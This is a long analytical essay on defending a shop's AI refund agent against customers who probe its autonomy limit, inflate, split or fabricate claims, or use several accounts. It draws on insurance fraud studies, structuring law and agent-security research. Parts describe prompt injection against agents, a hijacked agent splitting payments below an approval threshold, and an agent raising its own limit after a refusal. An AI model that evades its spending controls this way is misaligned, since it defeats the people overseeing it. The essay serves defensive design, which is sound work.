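The simplest defence is to stop giving reasons. The shop could answer every escalated request with a note that it has received the claim and will reply within two days. But if a $90 refund arrives in seconds and a $110 refund takes two days, users can still infer the limit from the timing. To hide it, the shop has to give the same reply at the same speed whether the agent or an employee decides.

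*Trident* (2026) applies this principle inside an agent. To protect the agent against instructions hidden in emails and web pages, it separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. A fixed program between them counts the information it lets through. A reply of OK or FAIL that could depend on hidden data counts as one bit, and a choice among k categories counts as log₂ k bits. If the budgets for a task add up to b bits, hidden text can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action, with the trusted inputs and random choices held fixed. When a person approves an action, the planning model receives only OK, with no marker or timing to indicate that anyone was asked.

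The same arithmetic applies to customers, though *Trident* was designed for a different threat. A refusal that gives one of four possible reasons can reveal up to two bits. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight ranges, so a customer who gets only three can at best narrow a limit between $0 and $1,000 to a $125 range. Restricting how much each customer can learn does little, however, if customers share their answers.

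Hiding the employee's involvement would also make probing riskier. If replies look alike, a prober who files a genuine $150 claim cannot tell whether the agent paid it or an employee approved it, so they learn nothing about the limit. They could learn about the limit only from a claim that an employee would refuse but the agent might pay if it were small enough. The prober would have to file false claims and leave them open until the shop decides, because they would learn nothing by withdrawing early.

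Uniform timing makes everyone, including honest customers, wait as long as the people whose claims go to an employee, even though the shop installed the agent to settle small claims in seconds. Honest customers also can't tell what to correct after a vague refusal, so someone whose photograph was too dark may send the same one three times. The shop can avoid most of the harm from vague refusals by explaining what evidence is missing without mentioning the amount.

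### A cost for failed requests

A charge for each request that fails would make probing less attractive. A user who keeps halving the range fails about half the time, so a charge of f dollars costs f/2 per request on average. The next answer is worth w/4 on each later claim. Looking only one answer ahead, the charge deters someone who plans m claims if

f > mw/2.

When $62.50 of uncertainty about the limit remains, a charge must exceed $31 to deter someone planning one claim and $3,125 to deter a group planning a hundred. No shop could charge $3,125, so charges mainly deter opportunists.

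If the shop returned the charge whenever a reviewer upheld the claim, honest customers would lose money only when reviewers wrongly refused their claims. But a customer with a genuine $110 claim who doesn't trust the reviewers would still have one more reason to ask for $99.

A system can discourage probing by requiring effort instead of money. Stripe suggests allowing the first payment attempt from an internet address without a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated scripts, and requiring one for further attempts over the next several hours. Similarly, a refund desk could accept the first escalated claim with a short form and ask for photographs or the return of the item for later claims. Most honest customers ask only once and would not notice the difference. The extra work falls on people who retry, including those with a good reason, and on people who share an address with someone else.

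According to Stripe, a legitimate business that retries failed payments in large bursts can look like a card tester, and card issuers may become warier of it as a result.

### Cooldowns after repeated denials

A cooldown temporarily blocks an account after a set number of failures. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that gives each action a risk score and adds points for a suspicious history. The system approves scores up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 and denies anything higher. Three denials within ten minutes start a cooldown, during which the system blocks everything from that identity. The identities in the tests are AI agents working for an institution, but a shop could count denials the same way for customer accounts.

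In one experiment, a single identity sent 500 requests that alternated between a forbidden money transfer and a harmless look-up of public data. This tested whether successful requests would stop the denials from adding up. They didn't, because an approval never lowers the denial count. The system approved two look-ups and denied three transfers, then blocked the remaining 495 requests. At the speed Fernandez reports, the whole run took less than a thousandth of a second, so it tested whether the block holds, but not what users do after it expires.

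About half of the blocked requests (248) were harmless look-ups. A shop that copied this rule would stop a customer with three refused claims from asking where a parcel is. It would do better to block only new refund claims and to remove a refusal from the count when a reviewer later reverses it.

The cooldown also depends on denials, but a customer looking for an autonomy threshold mostly triggers escalations. In another of Fernandez's tests, an identity repeated exactly the same borderline request ten times, and the system escalated three, denied three and blocked four. When the ten requests differed slightly in their target, the system escalated all ten and never started a cooldown. Refund claims on different orders would resemble the second case.

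If the shop counted escalations as well, the halving sequence described earlier would trigger a cooldown after its third request, when the customer knows only that the limit is below $125. But the remaining five requests include just two escalations, so the customer could wait once and finish. A ten-minute cooldown would barely hinder this customer. A cooldown of several days would be a bigger obstacle, but it would also affect honest customers more. A user who starts with small amounts and works upward would trigger only one escalation and no cooldown, though the shop would have a rising series of claims on record.

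Fernandez reports no false denials at any of five threshold settings, but the test included only 20 requests. An earlier version of the scoring did produce one, when eleven harmless look-ups within a minute raised the score of a later transfer enough that it was denied rather than escalated. Fernandez fixed this by counting each kind of activity separately. Even with this fix, a lower trigger catches probing sooner but also catches more people who are merely busy, and a shorter cooldown lets both groups resume sooner.

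### Detecting related requests

The shop can look for related requests instead of counting failures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this for image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier typically tries to fool it by sending a long series of nearly identical pictures and watching how the answers change. Each picture looks harmless on its own, so the researchers trained a network to recognise when a new query was suspiciously similar to earlier ones. Attackers who adapt to such detectors have since repeatedly evaded them by disguising the similarity between queries or spreading the queries over several accounts.

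Similarity checks also flag innocent users. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, give the example of a surveillance camera, which produces thousands of similar frames. They add a second test, of how the classifier's confidence scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each picture based on the previous answer, so the scores form a pattern over time, whereas the camera's frames don't depend on the answers. In their experiments, this method found all the attacks, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for another current detector.

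Going by the second test, a shop could look for customers who base each claim amount on the last reply, since the size of an honest claim depends on what the customer bought. Whether the next claim is larger or smaller is weak evidence by itself, because most claims are small and a claim large enough to escalate will usually be followed by a smaller one anyway. Claims that approach one amount in ever smaller steps are harder to explain innocently. In the halving sequence, the steps are $250, $125, $62.50, $31.25 and so on.

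Refund claims give a detector much less evidence than images do. The attacks that Lee and colleagues consider can require tens of thousands of queries, whereas finding a refund limit takes about eight. Two or three requests are very little evidence of probing, because an honest customer who lowers a $110 claim to $99 after an escalation is also responding to the last reply.

False alarms would outnumber real ones even if the 6% rate carried over. Suppose one in every thousand customers who retry is probing. The detector would flag that customer and about 60 honest ones. The shop could not justify closing all 61 accounts, but it could send the next few claims from each to an employee, whatever their size. Honest customers would wait longer for a refund, and the prober would get the same answer to every request and learn nothing more about the limit.

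## Invented and inflated claims that fit under the limit

A customer who knows the shop's $100 limit can invent a claim for an amount the agent will pay, such as $95, or reduce a larger false claim to that amount. A customer with a small but real loss can exaggerate it. For example, if one $40 piece of a $95 dinner set arrives broken, the customer can say that the whole set was broken.

Invented and inflated claims affect the shop's records differently. Suppose the shop normally pays 100 genuine claims a month, averaging $40. Ten invented claims of $95 would raise the number to 110 and the average to $45. If instead 20 of the genuine customers claimed $95 for a $40 loss, the number would stay at 100 and the average would rise to $51. The inflated claims would cost the shop an extra $1,100 and the invented ones $950, so a manager who watched only the number of claims would miss the more expensive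 problem.

### Small claims that insurers stopped examining

Straight-through processing in insurance is the closest long-running parallel to a refund agent. According to a 2019 article in Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, employees at insurers that introduced it paid claims below a set amount without sending an adjuster to assess the loss, and sometimes without asking for an invoice. Insurers typically set the limit at an amount where an expert assessment would cost more than the claim, such as $500 for baggage or $1,500 for water damage at home.

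In the months after the change, travel policyholders filed many more claims for about $400. Some homeowners invented water damage on several policies and described it in nearly identical words each time. Others had real damage, and repair firms that knew the limit helped them exaggerate it. A repair normally quoted at $500 might become a $1,500 claim, and in return the firm would charge the homeowner little or nothing.

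The $400 claims were about $100 below the limit. Policyholders may not have known the exact limit, or may have thought that $499 would look suspicious. A statistical test for an excess of claims just below $500 could have missed the $400 claims.

Another insurer began paying glass claims under $1,000 this way, and four months later the rate of glass claims jumped, with the new claims concentrated in particular communities. Neighbours may have told each other what works, but a local hailstorm or a glass repairer advertising in a few towns could also explain the pattern, and the article rules out neither. Some insurers responded by limiting each policyholder to two such claims a year, but friends and relatives could then repeat the trick on their own policies.

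These observations come from a fraud-detection vendor with a product to sell, which published them without counts, claim rates or a comparison with insurers that kept examining small claims. Some of the increase may have come from honest claims, because people who once thought a small loss wasn't worth the paperwork may claim for it when payment is quick. The article's statement that fraud would at least double once bots handled claims is a prediction.

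More recent evidence comes from health insurance in India. *Rebuilding Trust* (2025), by the consultancy BCG and the claims administrator Medi Assist, reports that fraud risk was highest for claims between ₹50,000 and ₹250,000 (roughly $560 to $2,800), where the money is worth the effort and checks are moderate. Larger claims need advance approval and face rigorous audits. Claims under ₹50,000 get few document checks. Their risk was only moderate, but it had risen over three years. Outlook Money's *How Routine Claims Become Soft Targets For Health Insurance Fraud* called these small claims "major fraud hotspots", which overstates the finding.

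Fraud can peak at mid-sized claims because a dishonest claimant weighs the amount against the chance of getting it. Suppose a false claim for ₹40,000 passes 95% of the time and one for ₹150,000 passes 60% of the time. The smaller claim brings in ₹38,000 on average, and the larger one ₹90,000. At the shop, where review begins abruptly at $100, dishonest customers have more reason to claim just under the limit.

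BCG suggests that insurers pushed fraud towards smaller claims by concentrating on large ones. It also describes fraud spreading among colleagues, who submit inflated outpatient bills after seeing one accepted. We would expect both patterns if users were learning a limit. But BCG published relative scores, not counts, and better detection would produce the same rise in small frauds. Medi Assist, which supplied the data, also sells claims administration. The average Indian health claim is about ₹32,000, so even a moderate rate of fraud in the lowest band could affect many claims.

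### Raising a real claim to reach a line

The academic evidence is more careful, but some of the best of it concerns a threshold that people want to exceed. In Massachusetts, the first insurer to pay an accident victim's medical costs does so regardless of fault. The victim can seek damages for pain and suffering only if the injury is serious, such as a fracture, or if treatment costs reach a set amount. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 6D* counts only "reasonable and necessary" expenses. In 1989 a reform raised the required amount from $500 to $2,000, which should have sharply reduced the number of these claims.

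Weisberg and Derrig (1993), in *Pricing Auto No-Fault and Bodily Injury Liability Coverages*, estimated how large the reduction should have been. They took a representative sample of 474 injury claims from accidents in 1985 and 1986, adjusted the medical bills for inflation and simulated which claims would still qualify. If people's treatment stayed the same, claims should have fallen to 57.8% of their earlier level. They then ran a second simulation that assumed build-up, where people add treatment to increase a claim. In this one, they raised the medical bills on claims that had already looked built up to about $2,200 where necessary, and the predicted level was 80.4%. Both figures allow for a 13.7% rise in claims for medical costs over the same period.

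The predicted fall did not happen. Weisberg and Derrig report that the second simulation's error was half that of the first, which implies that claims stayed at roughly their old level. Even the simulation that included build-up underestimated how much people would adapt.

In Weisberg and Derrig's sample of 839 medical-cost claims from 1989, the seriousness of the accident and injury explained only 4% of the variation in medical bills for strains and sprains, compared with 62% for injuries without a strain or sprain. In their model, a claimant who had a lawyer, saw only a chiropractor and was partly disabled for five weeks had an 85% chance of medical bills passing $2,000, compared with 2% for the same claimant with a medical doctor and no lawyer.

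Lawyers may encourage extra treatment, or people in worse pain may be more likely to hire a lawyer, and Weisberg and Derrig accept that a direct causal interpretation may be speculative. Pain from a sprain is also hard to measure, so some of the unexplained variation may reflect real differences between injuries. The fact that claims did not fall as expected is stronger evidence, although a general rise in willingness to claim could have hidden part of the reform's effect. Tobias wrote in *If Only Mass Were Mich* (1999) that average visits to doctors and chiropractors rose from 13 to 30 in the year after the change, but he was campaigning for a different system and gave no source.

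Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, used claims data from several states and estimated that modest thresholds halved the number of people who won damages. The effect may not have lasted. According to industry figures cited by Weisberg and Derrig, the share of Massachusetts claimants eligible to sue rose from 26% in 1977 to 54% in 1987. Inflation accounts for part of that rise, because medical costs grew while the threshold for suing stayed at $500.

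Inflating an injury claim takes months of appointments and produces bills that an insurer can check. A refund claim should be easier to inflate wherever the agent accepts the customer's word, because the customer just has to write that the whole dinner set broke when only part of it did.

Insurance adjusters can also negotiate down a claim that looks inflated, an option an agent lacks if it pays every claim under $100 in full. *Determinants of Total Compensation for Auto Bodily Injury Liability Under No-Fault* (Derrig and Weisberg, 2004) reports that fewer than 2% of these injury payments follow a completed trial and that most of the rest come from negotiation. In the 1993 study, claims that appeared built up settled for 22% less, other things being equal.

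### Saving up losses for the end of the year

Drivers in Taiwan appear to have changed the timing of their claims as well as the size. Li, Liu and Peng (2013), in *Expiration Dates in Automobile Insurance Contracts*, examined 489,975 comprehensive policies from 2003 and 2004. Between 32% and 41% of claims came in the last month of the policy year, compared with about 8% if claims were spread evenly. For policies from 2003, the average payment in that month was 28% lower than in the first eleven months.

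The premium rules help explain this. A year without a claim earned a 20% discount, a single claim left the driver's rating unchanged, and each further claim added 20%. Because premiums depended on the number of claims and not their size, a driver with three scratches paid less by saving them up and reporting them as one claim. A shop that allowed each customer two automatic refunds a year would create a similar incentive to make each refund larger.

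Li and colleagues offer two other explanations. Some drivers who had claimed nothing may have wanted part of their premium back. Car dealers who sold insurance alongside new cars may have encouraged unnecessary repairs, such as a new coat of paint. The records did not show which policies dealers had sold, and Li and colleagues state that they could not use the records to prove fraud.

*Collusion Between Retailers and Customers* (2026) uses records that identify the seller. They come from two Taiwanese insurers, one of which sold about 37% of its policies through dealer-owned agents in 2010. The dealers also had repair shops, so they were well placed to help a driver delay the claim for a real loss and inflate the bill. Insurers ignored claims from the last month of a policy when calculating the next premium, which favoured drivers who renewed for exactly one more year and then left. The paper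 tests whether those drivers filed in the last month more often than their age, car, premium and other recorded details would predict.

Among the 9,205 policyholders who claimed in 2010, the correlation remaining after these adjustments was 0.54 for policies sold through dealers. It was not statistically significant for the same insurer's other policies or for the second insurer, which never used dealers. Drivers whose policies had a deductible, the part of each loss that the driver pays, also filed unusually expensive claims at the end of the year. A first claim in the last month cost about $1,466 more than the separate effects of its order and timing would predict. Small invented claims would have lowered the average, so the higher cost points to inflated or combined losses.

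The pattern does not appear when the analysis uses the second-, third- or fourth-to-last month instead, which counts against a seasonal explanation. By 2018 the first insurer had cut the dealers' share to about 20%, and dealer-sold policies no longer stood out. The suspicious drivers still favoured the last month, regardless of who had sold the policy. The paper attributes the change to the dealers' weaker bargaining power, but the insurer had also stopped selling comprehensive policies without a deductible, so the two years aren't directly comparable.

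A deductible can discourage invented claims but encourage inflated ones. Dionne and Wang (2011), in *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?*, explain that a driver with a real loss has a reason to inflate it to get past the deductible. A driver with no loss has more reason to invent one if there is no deductible. This may be why Li and colleagues found fewer last-month claims on policies with deductibles, while the later study found the strongest signs of inflated claims on those policies. Similarly, a shop that charged $10 per refund would discourage some invented claims but give customers with real losses a reason to add $10 to theirs.

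Dionne and Wang also distinguished fraud from carelessness. Some theft policies in Taiwan paid a car's value at the start of the year, so a false claim became more profitable as the car lost value. In records from 2000 to 2007, claims for whole stolen cars on these policies rose as the year went on, but claims for partial thefts did not, although carelessness should have increased both.

### Photographs of damage that never happened

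Refund desks often ask for a photograph, which image generators have made easy to fake. In November 2025, Lu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese online shops had received AI-generated pictures of damaged goods during the Double 11 shopping festival. Some buyers photographed their fruit and used an AI tool to make it look mouldy. Another sent a picture of a rusty electric toothbrush.

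Later that month a seller named Gao went to the police in Guangzhou about a refund for dead crabs. The police confirmed that the buyer had made a synthetic video of the crabs on a phone, and they detained the buyer from November 29 to December 7, according to China Daily. Gao recovered the whole refund.

Few sellers would go as far to contest a small claim as the man described in City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate*. He sold a durian, received a photograph of a mouldy one, and concluded from his own packing footage that it was a different fruit. To prove this, he drove a 1,600-kilometre round trip twice and spent more than 5,000 yuan, about 25 times the refund. The police eventually determined that the buyer had fabricated the images. Paying the refund would have cost him far less, and people who invent small claims can count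 on most sellers to pay for that reason.

Reports from Europe are similar but less detailed. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes false damage claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. TVP World cites the fraud-detection firm Forter, which reports a sharp rise since 2025 and says organised groups are using the tactic at scale. Neither source gives a rate, and Forter benefits if the threat seems large.

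The known cases also tend to involve bad forgeries and determined sellers. One seller quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* thought the fakes were obvious to anyone. A convincing fake on a $30 order would get a refund and never be reported, so these stories show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

### What the limit cannot distinguish

If the agent pays every request at or below its limit, a false claim costs the shop the amount requested minus what the customer really lost. The agent pays a $95 request within the limit whether the customer lost $0, $40 or $95. Lowering the limit reduces the most that one false claim can cost, but the decision to pay still doesn't depend on the customer's real loss.

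A refund agent has one advantage over an insurer, which is that the shop knows what the customer paid. If code caps each refund at the price of the order, a customer can't get $95 for a $40 lamp. Customers can then inflate a claim only when the loss can be partial, as with the dinner set or a box of fruit in which two pieces have gone off. The cap doesn't stop invented claims, because a customer who reports an intact $95 lamp as broken is asking for no more than its price.

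Some false claims can be detected only by comparing them with others. *The New Face of Insurance Fraud Looks Just Like a Legitimate Claim* (Mittal, 2026) describes a group that staged accidents and filed 14 claims with Travelers, the American insurer where Mittal heads investigations. Each claim had plausible injuries and complete paperwork, and none raised a flag. Investigators found the group by mapping the people involved, which showed that the same lawyer, the same medical providers and some of the same supposed victims kept appearing.

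A very long series of small retail claims can go unnoticed. Palat reports in *Teen jailed for 11,900-order cosmetics refund scam worth $570,000* that a teenager in Shanghai abused a cosmetics platform's refunds 11,900 times. The goods were worth 4.76 million yuan in total, an average of 400 yuan (about $57) per order, well below the shop's limit.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

A demand for evidence works best when it is much harder for a dishonest customer to meet than for an honest one. Photographs once worked reasonably well because many people without damage had to borrow a picture. Claims Journal reports that after a flood in France, policyholders outside the affected area sent insurers photos of their friends' basements. An insurer that compares images across claims can catch a borrowed picture when it appears twice, and can find repeated invoices or descriptions the same way.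 Generated images weaken this defence because each one can be new, leaving no duplicate to find.

Sellers can ask for evidence that is harder to produce, such as a video or several photographs from different angles. NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds* reports that video evidence or AI-detection tools often disproved suspicious claims. But Digiday reports that when one company asked a customer for a video, the customer replied that there had been glass in the box, so they had thrown it away. Many honest people would do the same. Accepting this excuse lets anyone avoid the requirement, but rejecting it means refusing some genuine claims. A shop can avoid some of these disputes by telling customers at delivery to keep damaged goods until it has settled the claim.

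Detection software can also flag honest customers' photos. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have launched AI tools to identify fake refund images, but it gives no error rates. A shop that refused every flagged photo would also turn away people whose phones had sharpened or brightened a genuine one. When a photo is flagged, it is better to ask for the item back than to reject the claim.

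Records that don't pass through the claimant are generally more reliable. In BCG's figures for employers' health policies, claims that patients submitted for reimbursement had nine times the fraud risk of claims the insurer settled directly with a hospital. On individual policies, the risk scores were 20 for reimbursement and 8 for direct settlement. The patients and treatments may also have differed, so the paperwork may not explain the whole gap. A third party's records don't help much if it gains from a larger claim, as the repair firms and Taiwanese dealers did. A shop can supplement the carrier's delivery records with packing footage like the durian seller's.

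Requiring strong evidence for every claim would remove much of the speed the agent was meant to provide, but requiring it only above a certain amount creates another limit to game. If the shop asks for photographs only for claims over $50, it should expect more claims for $49.

Random sampling avoids that problem because a claim of any amount can be checked. Suppose the shop picks 60 claims that the agent has already paid, spends $10 checking the documents behind each, and finds that 12 were entirely false. The estimated share of false claims is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. The break-even amount is then $10/0.20 = $50, with a range of about $31 to $85. The shop has spent $600 to learn that its $100 limit is too high, which it could not have learned from the claims that reach its reviewers. The chance of a check may also deter some false claims.

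The shop should record how much of each claim was false, not just whether it was. If the 12 customers had real losses but claimed twice the amount, only half of each payment would be wrong. The effective share would be 10%, and the $100 limit would be about right. Both estimates will be too low if the checker accepts forged photographs, so the checker needs delivery records, returned goods or a call to the repairer as well as a second look at each photograph.

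## Splitting requests over time and accounts, and limits that add them up

Someone who falsely reports three $99 lamps as broken can avoid review by filing three claims instead of one for $297. The shop can punish customers for splitting claims, add the claims together, or do both, as American law does with cash transactions.

### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. If a bank knows that several deposits on one business day belong to the same person, it adds them up, so two $6,000 deposits on a Tuesday trigger a report. The same two deposits don't trigger a report if they are made on different business days or at different banks.

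In October 1986, Congress passed a law making it a crime to exploit these gaps, a practice called structuring. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* explains that several federal appeals courts had not treated splitting as a crime, which hampered prosecutions for laundering drug money. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for American bank examiners, defines structuring to include any amount of cash, any number of banks and days, and people acting together, provided the purpose is to avoid the report.

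Keeping deposits below the reporting threshold is a crime only if the purpose is to avoid a report. A restaurant owner who deposits the day's $8,000 in takings every evening breaks no law, but someone with $16,000 who deposits half today and half tomorrow to avoid a report commits a crime, even if the money came from a legal source.

Courts then disagreed about what prosecutors had to prove about a defendant's state of mind. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a sharply divided Supreme Court held that the defendant must have known that structuring was illegal, not just that banks had to report large cash transactions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of this knowledge, and people already convicted began to challenge the verdicts. Congress changed the law that September, and prosecutors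 have since had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

Bank records rarely show a customer's purpose. The FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells banks to check the account's history and other information about the customer before concluding that this is structuring.

### Seizures based on the pattern alone

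The US tax agency, the IRS, often acted on the pattern alone. The IRS has noted that the law lets the government seize money involved in structuring whether or not it came from a crime. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review of such seizures by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, concluded that the IRS had enforced the law mainly against people and businesses with legal income.

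The review used a random sample of 278 forfeiture cases in which structuring was the main ground for the seizure. The money was legal in 91% of them, and its owners included jewellery stores, restaurants, gas stations and scrap metal dealers, according to Bangor Daily News' *The IRS took millions from innocent people* (2017). Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* adds that 210 of these 252 cases involved businesses. In 231 cases, or 83% of the sample, the review found both a legal source and no breach of tax law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). The government took more than $17 million in those cases, an average of about $74,000 per case.

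In a passage quoted by the law firm Freeman Law, the review found that investigators had relied primarily on the pattern of transactions. In 54 cases, the owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping their transactions below $10,000. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that in most of these cases, the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had looked into the explanation.

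The 91% suggests that the pattern was a poor guide to who was laundering drug money or evading tax, but it is not an error rate for detecting structuring. Structuring legal money is still a crime, and people may do it because they expect a report to cause them trouble. The sample also excludes everyone whose deposits looked similar but whose money the government did not seize. In October 2014, the IRS changed its policy to stop seizing legal money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. ABA Banking Journal reports that the agency still handled some cases inappropriately after the change.

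A shop that closed accounts over a series of $99 claims would risk the same mistake. A customer with three broken lamps might file three claims because the form accepts one item at a time, or because they unpacked the lamps on different days. The shop also has less reason than a bank to care about splitting itself, because if all three claims are true, it has lost only the chance to check them.

### Keeping a running total

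A cumulative limit works without evidence of the customer's intent. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay each customer at most $150 in any 30-day period. The agent pays the first $99 claim and passes the second to an employee, who can look at both. The review makes honest customers wait, but it also means a dishonest customer has to get a false claim past the employee.

In an October 2026 study of step-up authorisation, Kodathala and colleagues had a hijacked agent split a large payment into pieces, each below the amount that required a person's approval. The attack succeeded in every scripted trial under all nine approval arrangements when the policy had no limit on the total, and in none when it had one. The result follows from arithmetic, so the trials add little evidence about real attackers, but they show that better approval screens and signatures can't protect a payment that never triggers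 a request for approval.

The default total in that system covers everything an agent does for a user except reading data. After five actions or $200 within ten minutes, the user has to approve the next action, even if a standing approval would have covered it. Because the total isn't tied to one recipient, an agent can't avoid it by switching payees.

A limit on total spending works only if the system keeps a record of earlier payments. AP2 is a payment standard whose Budget sets such a limit. When the researchers ran its reference software, two payments that were each within the budget but together exceeded it both passed, unless the company using the software stored past spending and supplied it to the check. A shop could therefore set a budget expecting it to cap total spending and get a second per-request limit instead.

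Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, work through an example. An agent may transfer 500 a day. If oₜ is the total sent so far, aₜ the next transfer and ℓ the limit, the transfer goes ahead only if

oₜ + aₜ ≤ ℓ.

The agent first transfers 350, which passes because 0 + 350 is less than 500. It then tries to transfer 300. A check on each transfer alone would approve this, because 300 is less than 500, but the running total would reach 650, so the system refuses. The total stays at 350, and the agent can still send up to 150 that day.

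The same system requires a high privilege level to change the limit, and the agent doesn't have it. Without this rule, an agent that had just been refused could raise the limit to 650 and try again.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 30 splitting attempts, 30 attempts to change the rules and 30 legitimate payments. It made no errors with the five models that produced valid runs. A check without memory scored 50% for four of the five. A language model acting as judge scored between 43% and 100%, depending on the model. It took about 15 seconds per decision, while the running total took less than a thousandth of a second. The researchers describe these cases as illustrations of the mechanism, not a statistical benchmark. Their system turns each action into a logical formula and gives it to a theorem solver, but simple addition is enough to catch a split transfer.

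Requests that arrive together can defeat a simple running total. If a customer sends ten $90 claims at once and the program checks them all before recording any, it compares each claim against a total of zero and the shop pays $900. Wang's rule engine for payment agents avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The engine releases the reservation only if it fails to sign the payment.

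The shop also has to decide what counts toward the total. Wang's engine sets a separate limit for each digital currency, with no combined cap, so an agent that has spent its limit in one currency can continue in another. If more than one of an agent's policies matches, the most permissive one decides the outcome. A refund desk would have a similar weakness if it capped refunds at $150 but didn't count store credit, discount codes or free replacements, because a customer who had reached the cap could then ask for store credit.

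### Fixed and rolling windows

Every cumulative limit adds up requests over some period. With a fixed window, the total resets to zero at a set time, such as midnight or the first of the month. A rolling window always covers the same length of time up to the present. Wang's engine uses rolling windows of 24 hours and seven days, and a fixed window for the calendar month.

A fixed window lets a customer collect up to twice the limit around the reset. If the shop allows $150 per calendar month, a customer can get $150 late on January 31 and another $150 early on February 1. A rolling window prevents this by applying the limit to every period of the same length, whenever it starts. Adding a shorter rolling limit to the monthly one, such as Wang's seven-day limit, also reduces what a customer can collect around the reset.

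A fixed window also resets everyone's allowance on the same date. A shop's customers might wait for a monthly reset and file their claims in the first days of each month, just as Taiwanese drivers saved up losses for the end of the policy year. A rolling window has no shared reset date, because each customer's allowance returns gradually as old refunds drop out.

Rolling windows are harder to explain than fixed ones. With a fixed window, the shop can say "You can claim again on March 1", but with a rolling window, a customer who had refunds of $60, $40 and $50 on different days gets the allowance back in three parts. The shop must also keep the date of every refund, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total.

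A limit on total spending doesn't limit how fast the money is spent. Wang describes an agent that may pay only during certain hours. Someone who has taken control of it could queue payments for the start of those hours and spend the rest of the daily budget within seconds, before the owner can react. The daily budget still caps the loss, but adding a limit over a shorter period, such as the $200 per ten minutes in Kodathala and colleagues' system, would slow the spending and give someone a chance to notice.

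### Splitting slowly

A customer who spreads requests out can stay under the limit in every window. A cap of $200 per ten minutes stops a sudden burst but would permit $28,800 a day, because a day contains 144 ten-minute periods. Limits over longer windows reduce how much a customer can collect over time. Each row in the table adds one more rolling limit to those above it.

| Limits on one account's unreviewed refunds | Most the account can collect in a year |
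|---|---|
| $100 per claim | No maximum |
| And $100 in any 24 hours | About $36,500 |
| And $150 in any 30 days | $1,950 |
| And $400 in any 365 days | $400 |

If the shop caps each refund at the price of the order, a customer also needs enough purchases to claim against. Someone who buys $1,950 of goods in a year and falsely reports all of them as broken would still get them for free under the 30-day limit.

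A yearly cap restrains this customer the most, but it also affects honest customers who order often. Suppose one order in twenty goes wrong and the average loss is $40. A customer with 52 orders a year would claim about $104, well under the $400 cap. One with 300 orders would claim about $600 and reach the cap around the end of August.

The shop could instead set the yearly cap as a share of what the customer has spent. At 5%, the customer with 300 orders would probably stay under the cap, and raising it by $100 would require spending another $2,000. The shop should exclude refunded orders from that total, because otherwise an order refunded on a false claim would still raise the cap for later claims.

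The structuring law has no time window, so it covers deposits made months apart if their purpose was to avoid the report, but prosecutors have to prove that purpose. A refund desk can adopt part of this approach by checking a customer's entire history whenever a claim reaches an employee for any other reason. Twelve monthly claims of $99, each for an item reported broken in transit, would justify a closer look even if they never exceeded the limit for any time window.

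### Spreading requests over many accounts

A cumulative limit on each account is much less effective if one person can open several accounts. Fernandez measured this with the Agent Control Protocol, which blocks an identity after three denials. In separate runs with 100, 500 and 1,000 coordinated identities, each identity made ten high-risk transfer requests.

| Identities | Requests | Denied | Blocked by the cooldown |
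|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The system blocked every identity after exactly three denials, and no identity's record affected another's. Fernandez describes the 3,000 requests as actions an attacker could execute before the system had blocked everyone, but the results list them as denials, so no transfer would have gone through. The group did get 3,000 attempts instead of three, which would help people who are probing for a limit or hoping the system occasionally makes a mistake.

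A smaller experiment more closely resembles a refund desk's situation, because it used transfers that the system would normally approve. One to five identities sent the same modest request to a shared account, with thresholds set low so that the limits would take effect quickly. Each identity got two approvals and one escalation before its first denial, so N identities got 2N transfers approved.

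Fernandez stresses that the total grows only in proportion to the number of identities, so cooperation gives no extra advantage. But the total can still be large for a shop where accounts are free. If the pattern held for 1,000 accounts and $99 refunds, the group would collect $198,000 before the system stopped every account.

The order of the requests affected how soon the first denial came. It came on the fourth request when one identity used up its chances before the next began, and on the sixteenth when five identities took turns. With N identities taking turns, the first denial comes on request 3N + 1, so 1,000 accounts would not see one until request 3,001. A shop that waited for a denial before looking for a coordinated group would notice a group that size very late.

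Fernandez proposes a counter shared by everyone who uses the same resource. If dᵢ(r, w) is the number of denials that identity i has received for resource r within a time window w, the shared count is

D(r, w) = Σᵢ dᵢ(r, w).

When D passes a threshold, the system would start a cooldown for all identities at once, but the protocol does not yet include this. A refund desk would need to count payments as well as denials, because a group that knows the limit may never be denied.

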